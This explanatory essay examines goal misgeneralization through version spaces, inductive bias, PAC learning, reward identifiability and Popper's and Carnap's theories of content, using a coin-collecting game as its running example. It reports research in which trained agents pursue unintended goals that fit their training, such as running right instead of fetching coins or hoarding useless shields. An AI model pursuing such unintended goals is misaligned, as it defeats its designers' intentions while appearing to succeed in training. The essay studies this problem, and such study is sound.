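# Which goal a learner adopts when many fit its training data: version spaces, logical content and inductive bias

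## Version spaces, and goals as hypotheses

Machine learning systems acquire a general rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Several rules nearly always fit a finite set of examples. For a classifier, the choice among those rules determines how it will sort new cases. For a system that acts, such as a game-playing program or a language model carrying out tasks, the choice can determine what goal it pursues. AI safety researchers use the term goal misgeneralization for cases where a system competently pursues, in new situations, an unintended goal that fitted its training data.

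The idea of a version space gives this problem an exact form. In *Version Spaces*, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell (1977) described how Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy, could keep track of every rule that its examples had not yet ruled out. He called these remaining rules the version space. Mitchell developed the idea in a 1978 thesis and a 1982 article, "Generalization as Search", and later presented it in a textbook, *Machine Learning* (Mitchell 1997). His rules classify objects, and a goal can play the same role because it sorts outcomes into those that count as success and those that don't.

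### A coin at the right-hand end

In a simple video game, a character starts at the left of a level. Two features describe the state in which each attempt ends: whether the character is touching a coin (C), and whether it is at the right-hand end of the level (R). That makes four types of end state. During training, the coin is always at the right-hand end. The character either reaches it and earns a reward, ending with both features, or fails on the way and earns nothing, ending with neither. No training attempt ends with just one feature. The example simplifies an experiment on the game CoinRun in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), in which trained agents generally ignored the coin once it was placed elsewhere.

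A hypothesis here is a rule that accepts or rejects each type of end state, so with four types there are 2⁴ = 16 hypotheses. The rewarded end states eliminate every hypothesis that rejects "both", which leaves eight. The unrewarded ones eliminate every hypothesis that accepts "neither", which leaves four.

| Surviving hypothesis | Both | Coin only | Right-hand end only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
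| "C and R" | accept | reject | reject | reject |
| "C" | accept | accept | reject | reject |
| "R" | accept | reject | accept | reject |
| "C or R" | accept | accept | accept | reject |

If the designers wanted the character to fetch coins, "C" is the intended goal. Nothing in the training data favours it over the other three.

### Candidate elimination, step by step

Mitchell defines the terms for any learning problem of this kind. An instance is a case to classify (here, a type of end state). The target concept, c, is the correct classification, and a training example pairs an instance x with its correct label c(x). The hypothesis space, H, is the set of all hypotheses the learner can represent or consider. A hypothesis h is consistent with the training examples D if h(x) = c(x) for every example in D. The version space is the set of all hypotheses in H consistent with D.

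One could find the version space by listing H and crossing out the hypotheses that don't fit the data. That works for 16 hypotheses but soon becomes infeasible, since six yes-or-no features already allow 2⁶⁴ labellings, about 18 billion billion. Mitchell's method instead uses an order among hypotheses. One hypothesis is more general than another if it accepts everything the other accepts and more. "C or R" is more general than "C", and "C" is more general than "C and R". A more specific hypothesis excludes more cases, and Karl Popper and Rudolf Carnap based their measures of logical content on this relation. The order is only partial, since "C" and "R" each accept a state that the other rejects, so neither is more general.

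The order lets the learner store two boundary sets instead of the whole version space. S holds its most specific members and G its most general ones, and every hypothesis in H that lies between a member of S and a member of G belongs to the version space too. Candidate elimination, Mitchell's algorithm, updates the two sets one example at a time:

- At the start, S contains the hypothesis that accepts nothing and G the hypothesis that accepts everything.
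- When a positive example arrives, the algorithm deletes any member of G that rejects it. It replaces any member of S that rejects it with the smallest generalizations that accept it, provided they still lie below some member of G.
- When a negative example arrives, it does the mirror image. It deletes members of S that accept the example, and replaces members of G that accept it with the smallest specializations that reject it and still lie above some member of S.

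Suppose that H contains all 16 labellings. The rewarded state with both features moves S up from "accept nothing" to "C and R", the smallest hypothesis that accepts that state, and leaves G unchanged. The unrewarded state with neither feature then moves G down from "accept everything" to "C or R", the largest hypothesis that rejects that state, which accepts the other three. The version space is everything from "C and R" up to "C or R", the four hypotheses in the table.

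Now let H contain only conjunctions, hypotheses that join requirements with "and". For each of the two features, a conjunction can require it to be present, require it to be absent, or leave it open. That gives 3 × 3 = 9 conjunctions, and the hypothesis that accepts nothing makes ten. The rewarded state again moves S to "C and R". The unrewarded state again rules out "accept everything", but "C or R", which replaced it before, is not a conjunction, so H does not contain it. To reject the state with neither feature, a conjunction must require the coin or require the right-hand end. The smallest specializations are therefore "C" and "R", and G keeps both.

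| | S and G, all labellings | S and G, conjunctions only |
|---|---|---|
| Start | accept nothing; accept everything | accept nothing; accept everything |
| After "both" earns a reward | "C and R"; accept everything | "C and R"; accept everything |
| After "neither" earns none | "C and R"; "C or R" | "C and R"; "C" and "R" |

Three hypotheses survive instead of four. Candidate elimination classifies a new case only when all the surviving hypotheses agree on it, and otherwise returns "don't know". With conjunctions, the learner still returns "don't know" for a state with only the coin and for a state with only the right-hand end. But it has learned that at most one of these two states is acceptable, because the only hypothesis that accepted both has been eliminated.

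With more features, the restriction to conjunctions can let the learner classify many more cases it has not seen. In an example from *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, the learner has to predict which articles a user reads. Each article is described by whether it concerns crime, is academic, is local, and concerns music, which gives 16 combinations. After five examples, S is "crime and not local", G is "crime", and no other hypothesis lies between them. The two disagree only about local crime articles, which make up four of the eleven unseen combinations, so the learner can classify the other seven.

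A version space limited to conjunctions can easily become empty. If the game's designers also rewarded coin-only and end-only states, the only conjunction that accepts every rewarded state would be "accept everything", which wrongly accepts "neither", so no hypothesis would fit the data. A single mislabelled example can also empty the version space, because the basic method assumes that the data contain no errors.

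### Why a learner without bias cannot generalize

Mitchell argues that a learner that keeps all 16 labellings and assumes nothing can never classify a case it has not seen. Of the four surviving labellings, "C" and "C or R" accept the coin-only state, while "R" and "C and R" reject it. The end-only state also splits them two against two.

The tie is exact for any number of features. Given a labelling that fits the data and an unseen instance x, changing only the label of x produces another labelling. This one is also in H, because H contains every labelling, and it also fits the data, because x is not in the data. The version space therefore consists of pairs that disagree only about x, so exactly half of its labellings label x positive. Further examples shrink the version space, but the split stays even until x itself appears as an example. In lecture notes on Mitchell's material, Riddle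 (1999) concludes that a learner with no prior assumptions has "no rational basis for classifying any unseen instances".

The count doesn't show whether some labellings are more probable than others. Perhaps the world contains more games about fetching coins than about running right. But a learner that uses such a fact got it from somewhere other than its training examples, and the field calls this addition inductive bias. In a 1980 definition that Gordon and desJardins (1995) quote, Mitchell counts as bias anything that leads a learner to prefer one generalization to another, apart from whether each fits the training examples.

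The later textbook definition is sharper. Let L(x, D) be the label that a learner L gives to instance x after training on D. The inductive bias of L is any minimal set of assertions B such that, for every target concept, every set of training examples for it and every instance x,

(B ∧ D ∧ x) ⊢ L(x, D).

The sign ⊢ means "logically entails". B is the minimum one must add to the data to deduce the learner's classifications. The bias is therefore the missing premise that turns the learner's inductive leap into a valid argument.

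Candidate elimination needs the premise that H contains the target concept. The target fits its own examples, so if it is in H, it is also in the version space. When all members of the version space give x the same label, the target must give x that label too, so the learner's label follows from the premise and the examples. A rote learner needs no premise because it only looks up stored examples and makes no inductive leap. Find-S, another of Mitchell's algorithms, needs a stronger premise than candidate elimination. It keeps a single hypothesis, starting with the most specific one and generalizing only as far as each positive example requires. In the coin game it stops at "C and R" and rejects both unseen types of state. Deducing those rejections requires assuming that the target is a conjunction and that an instance is negative unless the positive examples force it to be positive.

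*Artificial Intelligence* calls a limit on the hypothesis space H a restriction bias, or language bias, and a ranking of the hypotheses inside H a preference bias. Its example of a preference bias is decision tree learning. Trees can represent every yes-or-no function, so the hypothesis space excludes none of these functions, but the learner favours small trees over large ones. The book also describes a search bias, which occurs when an algorithm's result depends on the route it takes through the space.

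In the coin game, the difference shows when more data arrive. Suppose one learner can represent only conjunctions, while another can represent all 16 labellings but prefers the most specific one that fits. If the coin-only and end-only states are also rewarded, the first learner has no hypothesis left, whereas the second moves from "C and R" to "C or R". Contradicting evidence overrides a preference, but without that evidence a preference can determine the outcome as firmly as a restriction.

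When all labellings are available, a preference for specific hypotheses selects "C and R", and a preference for general ones selects "C or R". Neither preference decides between "C" and "R", the pair that matters most to the designers, because each accepts two of the four types of state and the general-to-specific order ranks neither above the other. A learner that ends up with one of them has some other bias, perhaps because one feature is easier to detect or to connect with reward.

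Modern neural networks can represent all four surviving rules, so which one a network learns depends mostly on its preference among them. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) consider two settings of a network's parameters that do equally well on the training data but differ on the test data. They write that which one training produces depends on the network's inductive biases and on random effects such as the initial parameter values. Mitchell's definition treats the learner's output as a fixed function of the data, so applying it to a neural network requires counting the random starting point as part of the learner.

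### When the hypotheses are goals

The coin game is an example of reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing an action in each situation, so that it collects more reward. The designers write the reward function, which sets the reward for each step.

Reinforcement learning differs from Mitchell's setting because no teacher labels goals, or even end states, for the agent. The agent receives rewards only for what it does, so outcomes it could reach but never tries are left unlabelled, just like outcomes the environment makes impossible. Another difference is that training produces a policy, and an observer who describes the agent's goal is describing a pattern in that policy's behaviour.

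The most consequential change is that training acts on behaviour, so a goal can survive even when the rewards contradict it, as long as pursuing it leads to well-rewarded actions. Shah and colleagues show this with a small grid world in which an agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster hits it. Shields protect the agent from monsters but earn no points. They trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. Later in these longer episodes, trained agents had often destroyed all the monsters, so shields were useless. The agent still kept gathering them, and it collected more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on the longer episodes.

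Candidate elimination would have discarded "collect shields" at the first shield that brought no reward. Reinforcement learning kept something close to it, since an agent with that goal does well while monsters are around. For agents, the useful notion is therefore a training-consistent goal, one that would produce the behaviour that training rewarded if the agent pursued it competently. In the coin game, the training-consistent goals among the 16 labellings are exactly the four in the version space. Richer environments may have many more training-consistent goals than goals that strictly fit the reward data.

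A trained system's adopted goal is the one that best predicts what it does in new situations. Finding it can take more than one test. If the coin is on a ledge halfway along the level, an agent with the goal "C" takes it and an agent with the goal "R" jumps past it. An agent with the goal "C or R" also takes the coin if it values early success, so this level doesn't distinguish it from the "C" agent. If the character instead starts near the right-hand end, with the coin far to the left, the "C" agent goes left and the other two go right. The goal "C and R" predicts nothing in either level, because no end state there satisfies it.

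Langosco and colleagues gave the first formal definition of goal misgeneralization. In their terms, the intended objective is the reward function that the designers trained on, and the behavioural objective is the one that the agent appears to optimize. Their test compares two explanations of the path an agent takes through a new environment. One assumes that the agent is pursuing some reward function, and averages over the possible reward functions, each with a prior weight. The other assumes that the agent is a device following a fixed rule, and averages over such rules. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if the goal-directed explanation makes its paths more probable, on average, than the other explanation does, and its reward in the new environment is low. The same calculation gives a probability for each candidate objective, by Bayes' rule. Those probabilities depend on the prior weights,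 so an observer inferring an agent's goal also needs an inductive bias.

Shah and colleagues wanted a definition that also covers systems trained by other means. They count a goal as consistent with a system's behaviour in a given setting if the system performs that task well there without further tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the system's behaviour in the test setting is consistent with some other goal but not with the intended one, even though the system has the capabilities the intended goal requires. A game character that gets stuck at the first obstacle in a new level does not count, because it lacks those capabilities. The definition does not require the system to represent a goal internally or to desire it.

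Both definitions leave some room for judgement. Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the earlier definition formalizes goal-directedness but does not specify what counts as low reward. Experimenters need a reference point, such as the score of a policy that cannot see the coin, because a character that runs toward the right-hand end will touch some coins by accident and collect some reward.

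### Rewards that no behaviour can tell apart

Researchers met a closely related problem earlier in inverse reinforcement learning, which works in the opposite direction, inferring a reward function from behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell identified "degeneracy" as a key issue, meaning that any observed policy is optimal under a large set of reward functions. Different reward functions may therefore count as one goal or as several, and we need to know when the difference matters to say which goal a learner adopts.

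Some differences between reward functions never affect behaviour. Doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best. Neither does potential shaping, which gives each state s a number Φ(s), the potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for a step from s to s′. Here γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 by which the agent devalues each further step of delay. Over an episode the additions cancel, because each step adds the discounted potential that the next step subtracts. If end states have potential zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy's total from a given start changes by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. In the coin game, a designer could add a bonus for each step towards the coin and a matching penalty for each step away. The new reward function would differ from the old one almost everywhere, but the best policy would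 be the same wherever the coin lay.

"C" and "R" differ in another way, in that they favour the same behaviour in the training levels but different behaviour when the coin moves. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) give a general criterion for when ambiguity is harmless. Let f(R) be the data that a reward function R would generate, and g(R) what one ultimately wants to compute from R. The ambiguity is harmless if any two reward functions with the same f also have the same g. Here, f is the best behaviour in the training levels, and g is the best behaviour in the levels where people will use the system. Shaped versions of a single goal meet this criterion, but "C" and "R" do not.

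Their catalogue of reward changes that the data cannot reveal includes one that closely fits the coin game. If a transition is impossible in the environment, its reward can take any value without changing which policy is optimal. While the coin sits at the right-hand end, the agent cannot get the coin without also reaching the end. A reward function could assign +10 or -10 to getting the coin alone, and the best policy in training would be the same. Once the coin moves, that outcome becomes possible and its reward can affect which policy is best.

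More data of the same kind will not remove this ambiguity. The results of Skalse and colleagues hold even in the limit of infinite data. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. For agents whose policies keep some randomness, they propose observing behaviour under the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors.

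*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) extends the point to training with a proof. An intended and an unintended objective show "goal-environment ambiguity" on a set of training conditions if exactly the same policies are optimal for both in each condition. They are substantially divergent if, in some condition outside the set, every policy that is optimal for the unintended objective does very badly by the intended one. If an agent is capable of pursuing the unintended objective everywhere, its policies in training are optimal for that objective and hence for the intended one too. A training process that may return any capable, well-performing agent may therefore return this one, which does very badly by the intended objective in some condition outside training. Because the proof assumes that training may return any such agent, it leaves out inductive bias. It shows that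 misgeneralization can happen but doesn't indicate how often it will.

### What a PAC guarantee covers

Learning theory's best-known guarantees about unseen cases come from the framework of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. In Haussler's (1986) account, *Quantifying the inductive bias in concept learning*, training examples are independent random draws from a fixed probability distribution, which the learner need not know. The error of a hypothesis is the probability that it misclassifies a new draw from the same distribution. A good learner will probably (with a chance of at least 1 − δ) find an approximately correct hypothesis (one with an error of at most ε).

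The simplest such guarantee is a statement about version spaces. A hypothesis whose error is at least ε survives a single random example with probability at most 1 − ε. It survives m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). Adding this up over all the hypotheses in H, the chance that any bad one remains in the version space is at most |H|e^(−εm), where |H| is the number of hypotheses. Lecture slides entitled *Computational Learning Theory*, which credit the theorem to a 1988 paper by Haussler, turn this into a number of examples that is sufficient:

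m ≥ (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)).

For the ten conjunctions of the coin game, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, that comes to 139 examples. The formula also shows how much bias reduces the number of examples needed. With 20 features, a learner restricted to conjunctions needs 532 examples, while one that admits every labelling needs about 14.5 million. Only about a million distinct instances exist, so the bound gives no reason to expect the second learner to do better than memorizing them.

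None of this helps to separate "C" from "R". The error in the theorem is measured on the training distribution, which never produces a state with just one feature. All four surviving hypotheses therefore have zero error, whichever of them the designers intended and however large m becomes.

One biased learner can represent only four rules about the coin: accept always, never, when the character touches the coin, or when it does not. Another can represent only the four corresponding rules about the right-hand end. With four hypotheses each, both need 120 examples for the guarantee above. After training, the first learner has only "C" left and the second has only "R", and both satisfy the guarantee perfectly. If the designers wanted the coin and it later moves, so that nine in ten end states have only one of the two features, the second learner misclassifies those states.

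Haussler's measure of the strength of a bias also gives the two learners the same score. The measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the size of the largest set of instances that the hypotheses can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way. A lower dimension means a stronger bias. The set of all 16 labellings has dimension four, while the coin rules and the right-hand-end rules each have dimension two. The dimension indicates how fast a learner will settle on something that works on the training distribution. It does not show which of two equally small sets of hypotheses the learner has, and in the coin game the goal depends on which set it is.

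The difficulty remains even if the coin and the right-hand end don't match perfectly. If one training attempt in a hundred finished with only one of the two features, "R" would have an error of 0.01 against the target "C", well inside the tolerance of 0.05. There would also be about one chance in four that none of the 139 examples refuted "R".

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove a corresponding result for reinforcement learning. They call a level distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the unintended goal falls short of the best possible return on the intended goal by more than a constant C. Returns run from 0 to 1. Suppose distinguishing levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of the levels met afterwards, and that on every other level a policy can be optimal for both goals. A policy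 can then follow the unintended goal everywhere and lose at most α during training. If training accepts any policy within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, such a policy can pass training and then fall short by more than βC afterwards. With β = 0.9 and C = 0.5, a policy within one per cent of the best in training could lose over 45 per cent of the achievable range in use. They state that they characterize the possibility of misgeneralization and do not model inductive bias, so the theorem can't be used to predict whether a given learner will end up with such a policy.

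## What a hypothesis rules out: Popper and Carnap on content

Four goals in the coin game fit the training data, so anything that favours one of them must come from outside the data. It could come from the hypotheses themselves, because some exclude more possibilities than others. A statement's logical content is what it excludes. The philosophers Karl Popper and Rudolf Carnap both developed ways to compare statements by content, but they disagreed about whether a learner should prefer more content or less.

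### Potential falsifiers

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959; first published in German in 1934), Popper discusses a problem much like that of a version space. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of measured points, so the measurements alone cannot determine which curve is the law. He proposes comparing theories by what they forbid.

A basic statement reports that something happened at a particular place and time. A theory's potential falsifiers are the basic statements that contradict it, and together they make up its empirical content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example of the conservation of energy, which one can read as "there is no perpetual motion machine". A report of such a machine in a given place would contradict the law. Popper reserved the term "logical content" for everything non-trivial that follows from a statement.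 Both notions rank purely empirical statements in the same order, so the difference does not matter here.

Popper compared theories by inclusion, because every empirical theory has infinitely many falsifiers and counting them does not work in general. One statement is more falsifiable than another if its falsifiers include all of the other's and more. A tautology has no falsifiers, a self-contradiction has all of them, and empirical statements lie in between. Many pairs of statements cannot be compared this way. If we read each goal in the coin game as a condition on the end state, this ranking reverses Mitchell's general-to-specific order, and "C" and "R" are again not comparable.

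The more content a statement has, the lower its logical probability, Popper's term for the probability it has because of its logical form. Of two comparable statements, the one that excludes less is more probable because it can be false in fewer ways.

He identified two ways of increasing content, universality and precision. Consider four claims about orbits:

- All heavenly bodies move in circles.
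- All planets move in circles.
- All heavenly bodies move in ellipses.
- All planets move in ellipses.

The first hypothesis entails the other three. Replacing "heavenly bodies" with "planets" makes it less universal, and replacing "circles" with "ellipses" makes it less precise, because a circle is a special kind of ellipse. Widening A makes a claim of the form "every A is B" more universal, and narrowing B makes it more precise. Either change gives the claim more content.

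### Simplicity as falsifiability

Inclusion cannot rank "the orbit is a circle" against "the orbit is a parabola", since neither kind of curve includes the other. For such cases Popper compared how many observations are needed to refute each hypothesis. Refuting the circle hypothesis takes at least four points, because a circle can be fitted to three, so he gave it dimension three. The parabola hypothesis has dimension four and the ellipse hypothesis has dimension five. Each dimension equals the number of free parameters in the curve.

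Popper then equated simplicity with falsifiability. A straight line is simpler than a parabola because it takes fewer points to refute. He therefore valued simple theories because they tell us more and are easier to test, not because they are elegant. He thought that Kepler succeeded partly because he began with circular orbits, a hypothesis that the astronomical data could clearly refute. Popper also quotes the philosopher William Kneale, who argued that we eliminate false hypotheses most quickly if we always assume the simplest hypothesis that fits the facts.

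That advantage depends on further tests. In the coin game, a single end state with only the coin would refute two of the four surviving hypotheses, whether or not it was rewarded. Training contains no such state, so a learner that starts with a highly falsifiable goal may keep it.

### Carnap and Bar-Hillel's two measures

Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952), in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, measured content using very simple formal languages, each with a finite list of individuals and a finite list of yes-or-no properties. A state description specifies which properties each individual has. In their example, a census records whether each of three inhabitants is male or female and young or old. Each inhabitant can have one of four combinations, so there are 4³ = 64 state descriptions.

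A function m gives each state description a positive weight, and the weights add up to 1. For any statement h, m(h) is the total weight of the state descriptions in which h is true. The two measures of content are

cont(h) = 1 − m(h) and inf(h) = −log₂ m(h).

The first is the weight of the possibilities that h excludes. The second is measured in bits and rises by one each time the weight of the remaining possibilities halves.

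Carnap and Bar-Hillel wanted both measures because their intuitions about adding information conflicted. Suppose someone learns that the character is touching the coin, and then that it is at the right-hand end. If the two facts are independent, the second seems to provide as much information as the first. The inf measure agrees, since each fact adds one bit. But the first fact adds 1/2 to cont and the second only 1/4, because the first has already excluded some of the possibilities the second excludes.

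For a single end state, the properties C and R give four state descriptions, one for each type of end state. If each description has weight 1/4, the surviving goals have the following content.

| Goal, as a condition to bring about | Types of end state excluded | cont | inf |
|---|---|---|---|
| "C and R" | 3 | 3/4 | 2 bits |
| "C" | 2 | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| "R" | 2 | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| "C or R" | 1 | 1/4 | 0.415 bits |

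Preferring hypotheses with high content thus gives the same result as preferring specific ones, and preferring hypotheses with high probability gives the same result as preferring general ones. The numbers allow "C" and "R" to be compared, which inclusion did not, but the two come out equal.

### The ranking depends on the proposition

The table treats a goal as a description of the end state the agent should bring about. But training provides evidence about which states earn rewards, and a goal can also express two claims about that. For the goal "C", one is "all states with the coin earn a reward", which an unrewarded state with the coin would falsify. The other is "only states with the coin earn a reward", which a rewarded state without the coin would falsify.

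To measure the content of these claims, we can treat the four types of end state as the individuals and earning a reward as the only property. The state descriptions are then the 16 labellings that made up the hypothesis space earlier. If all 16 have equal weight, a claim has one bit of content for each type of end state whose label it fixes.

| Goal | "All such states earn a reward" | "Only such states earn a reward" | Both claims together |
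|---|---|---|---|
| "C and R" | 1 bit | 3 bits | 4 bits |
| "C" | 2 bits | 2 bits | 4 bits |
| "R" | 2 bits | 2 bits | 4 bits |
| "C or R" | 3 bits | 1 bit | 4 bits |

Popper's distinction explains why the first two columns rank the goals in opposite orders. "All states with the coin or the right-hand end earn a reward" is the most universal of the "all" claims. "Only states with both earn a reward" is the most precise of the "only" claims, because it means that every rewarded state has both features. Later theories of concept learning contain a similar opposition between a size principle, which favours narrow concepts, and a preference for weak hypotheses, which favours broad ones.

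A complete classification rule makes both claims, so all four goals have the same content. They also add the same amount of information to the training data. Carnap and Bar-Hillel define the information that h adds to evidence e as inf(h and e) − inf(e). The training data fix the labels for "both" and "neither", and each surviving goal adds two bits by labeling the two remaining cases. Anyone who calls either "C and R" or "C or R" the boldest goal has already decided which of the two claims matters.

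### Learning from experience

The same weights provide an inductive logic, a theory of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Carnap defined the degree of confirmation of h on evidence e as

c(h, e) = m(h and e) / m(e).

This is the share of the possibilities left open by the evidence, measured by weight, in which the hypothesis is true. It depends on how m distributes the weights.

Carnap and Bar-Hillel point out that if every state description gets equal weight, an apparently neutral choice, experience "cannot teach us anything about the future". With three individuals and one property, there are eight state descriptions, each with a weight of 1/8. The first two individuals both have the property in two of these, and the third also has it in only one of those two. After we observe that the first two have the property, the probability that the third has it is therefore 1/2, the same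 as before any observation. Mitchell's unbiased learner is in the same position, since its remaining hypotheses split evenly on every unseen case.

Carnap's alternative gives equal weight to structure descriptions, each of which groups the state descriptions that differ only in which individuals have which properties. With three individuals and one property there are four groups, for zero, one, two and three positives, and each gets a weight of 1/4. The single state description with three positives gets its group's whole 1/4, while the three with two positives get 1/12 each. The first two individuals are both positive in the state description with three positives and in one of those with two, for a total weight of 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3. Given that the first two are positive, the probability that the third is too is (1/4) / (1/3) = 3/4.

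With one property, this method agrees with Laplace's rule of succession. After s observations of which s₁ were positive, the next is positive with probability (s₁ + 1)/(s + 2). Carnap placed it within a whole family of methods in *The Continuum of Inductive Methods* (1952). If individuals can be of κ kinds, and sᵢ of the s observed so far were of kind i, the probability that the next one is of kind i is

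(sᵢ + λ/κ) / (s + λ).

The parameter λ controls how much evidence it takes to move the learner away from its initial expectation of 1/κ. At λ = 0 the learner predicts with the observed frequency, so after two positives it gives a third a probability of 1. Setting λ = κ gives equal weight to structure descriptions, and with one property (κ = 2) the probability is 3/4. As λ grows without limit, the probability approaches 1/2, the value for equal weight on state descriptions. λ thus expresses an inductive bias as a single number, which the data do not determine.

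Equal weight on structure descriptions does produce a preference after training when applied to the 16 labellings of the coin game. "C and R" and "C or R" each have a probability of 0.3, while "C" and "R" each have 0.2. "C" and "R" tie because Carnap required m to treat all individuals alike, and swapping the coin-only state with the end-only state turns "C" into "R".

Treating each training attempt as an individual does not help either. The properties are then C, R and earning a reward, which gives eight kinds of attempt. After a million attempts, the learner has still seen none that ended with only the coin. For every λ above zero, the formula gives the rewarded and unrewarded versions of such an attempt the same small probability, so if one does occur, it has a 1/2 chance of earning a reward. These methods learn about a kind only from instances of that kind, so they don't apply what they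 learn from states with both features to states with one.

### Should a learner prefer improbable hypotheses?

Popper wanted scientists to prefer theories with high content, which are the logically improbable ones. Harold Jeffreys and Dorothy Wrinch had argued in 1921 that laws with fewer adjustable parameters are simpler. Popper agreed, but he gave simpler laws a lower prior probability, whereas Jeffreys and Wrinch gave them a higher one.

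One argument for Popper's view is that a hypothesis can be made probable by having it assert very little. A tautology has probability 1 but is useless as a theory. Scientists who wanted probable hypotheses would also have little use for general laws, which get low probabilities on Carnap's measures. Suppose a world contains n individuals, the first s all have some property, and structure descriptions have equal weight. The probability that all n have the property is then (s + 1)/(n + 1). After 99 positive cases in a world of a million individuals, that is about 0.0001, and it approaches zero as the world grows.

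Carnap addressed the problem in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) by arguing that an engineer who relies on a law needs it to hold only in the next few cases, not throughout the universe. In the same example, the probability that the next individual has the property is 100/101, or about 0.99. Carnap concluded that one can make well-supported predictions without assigning the law a high probability.

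Popper also argued that a hypothesis can have strong support from the evidence and still be improbable. Suppose someone rolls a die and reports that the result is even. The probability of a six rises from 1/6 to 1/3, and the probability of some other number falls from 5/6 to 2/3. The report supports "six" and counts against "not six", yet "not six" remains more probable. In a preface to the 1962 edition of his book, Carnap distinguished two meanings of "confirmation": how firmly the evidence entitles us to believe a hypothesis, and how much the evidence increases that firmness. His numbers measured the first, while Popper's objection concerned the second.

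A defender of Jeffreys can also reply that entailment constrains the relative probability of two hypotheses only when they are nested. "The curve is a straight line" entails "the curve is a straight line or a parabola", so it cannot be the more probable of the two. But neither "the curve is a straight line" nor "the curve is a parabola and not a straight line" entails the other, so the rules of probability allow the straight line to be more probable. A follower of Popper can answer that the rules equally allow the reverse, so the preference for straight lines still needs a justification.

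For the coin game, that exchange matters more than the rest of the dispute. As complete classification rules, the four goals exclude one another and have equal content, so Popper's rule does not choose between them, and anyone can consistently give "C" or "R" the highest prior. Each goal entails every training label, so Bayes' rule multiplies all four probabilities by the same factor. With equal weights on the 16 labellings, each goes from 1/16 to 1/4. The data therefore confirm all four equally in Carnap's sense of raising their probability, and in his sense of how probable they end up, the goals stay in the same order as before training.

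### Idle conjuncts

If more content is always better, adding unrelated claims can improve a theory. "All planets move in ellipses and all swans are white" has more potential falsifiers than its first half. A self-contradiction has the most content, with a cont of 1 and an infinite inf. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted this result and wrote that a contradiction is "too informative to be true".

*On Quantifying Semantic Information* rejects the idea that a contradiction has the most content, because a contradiction does not narrow down how things might be. It also objects that the measures ignore truth. On a hot, rainy and windy day, the true statement that it is all three has three bits of content, and so does the false statement that it is none of them. The paper follows the philosopher Luciano Floridi in tying information to truth, and instead measures how close a statement comes to the truth.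 This approach is hard to apply to goals, because the closest thing to a true goal is the intended one, and a learner that could already identify the intended goal would not face the problem of choosing among the goals that fit its training data.

Idle conjuncts matter in practice for goals, because training environments share many features. Suppose every training level has a blue background. "Touch the coin in a level with a blue background" then fits the data as well as "touch the coin" does, and it has one more bit of content as a condition to bring about. A learner that maximized this kind of content would add every condition that held in all the successful attempts. It would end up at S, the most specific boundary of the version space, and would have nothing to aim for in a level with a red background.

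In a note from 1972, Popper restricted the comparison to theories that address at least some of the same problems, and excluded ad hoc hypotheses. This handles the swan example, since swans have no bearing on planetary motion. It may not handle the blue background example, because someone has to judge that a level's colour is irrelevant to its reward, and the training data contain no evidence for that judgement.

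### Dependence on the language

Both numerical measures also depend on the language used to describe the possibilities. Popper raised this objection to Carnap's programme. He argued that any measure of the content of a claim such as "all adult men are less than nine feet high" depends on how one measures height, which logic does not supply. He also thought that a fixed list of basic properties would hamper scientists, who revise their concepts as their theories change. Carnap and Bar-Hillel acknowledged that their languages were too simple for most of science and could not express quantities such as length and mass.

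In the coin game, a small change of vocabulary breaks the tie between "C" and "R", even though the game and the goals stay the same. Suppose the language describes the character's position as left, middle or right-hand end, instead of only recording whether it is at the right-hand end. Of the six possible final states, "C" excludes three and "R" excludes four, so with equal weights "C" still has one bit of content but "R" has about 1.58. If the language instead distinguished two ways of missing the coin, such as passing above it and passing below it, "C" would have more content than "R" by the same amount.

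Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that the same difficulty affects learning from experience. He called an object "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain time t, or blue and not examined before t. Every emerald examined before t is both green and grue. The hypotheses "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit those observations equally well, but the first implies that an emerald first examined after t will be green, and the second that it will be blue.

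The conflict can be calculated exactly under Carnap's method of giving equal weight to structure descriptions. Suppose that emeralds can only be green or blue, that two examined before t are green, and that a third will be examined after t. In a language whose basic predicate is "green", the third emerald is green with probability 3/4. In a language whose basic predicate is "grue", the first two are grue, so the third is grue, and therefore blue, with probability 3/4. The results differ because the two languages group the same eight state descriptions into different structure descriptions. Giving equal weight to state descriptions instead avoids the conflict, since the probability is 1/2 in both languages, but then the two examined emeralds have no effect on the prediction.

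Carnap replied that inductive logic should use purely qualitative predicates, and that "grue" is not one because its definition mentions a time. Goodman answered that this depends on which predicates one starts with. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if examined before t, otherwise green) would have to mention a time to define "green". Goodman's solution was to prefer predicates that people have often used in past predictions, which he called entrenched. On this view, the preference comes from the learner's history and not from logic. A neural network's equivalent of entrenched predicates might be the features that earlier training has made it good at detecting.

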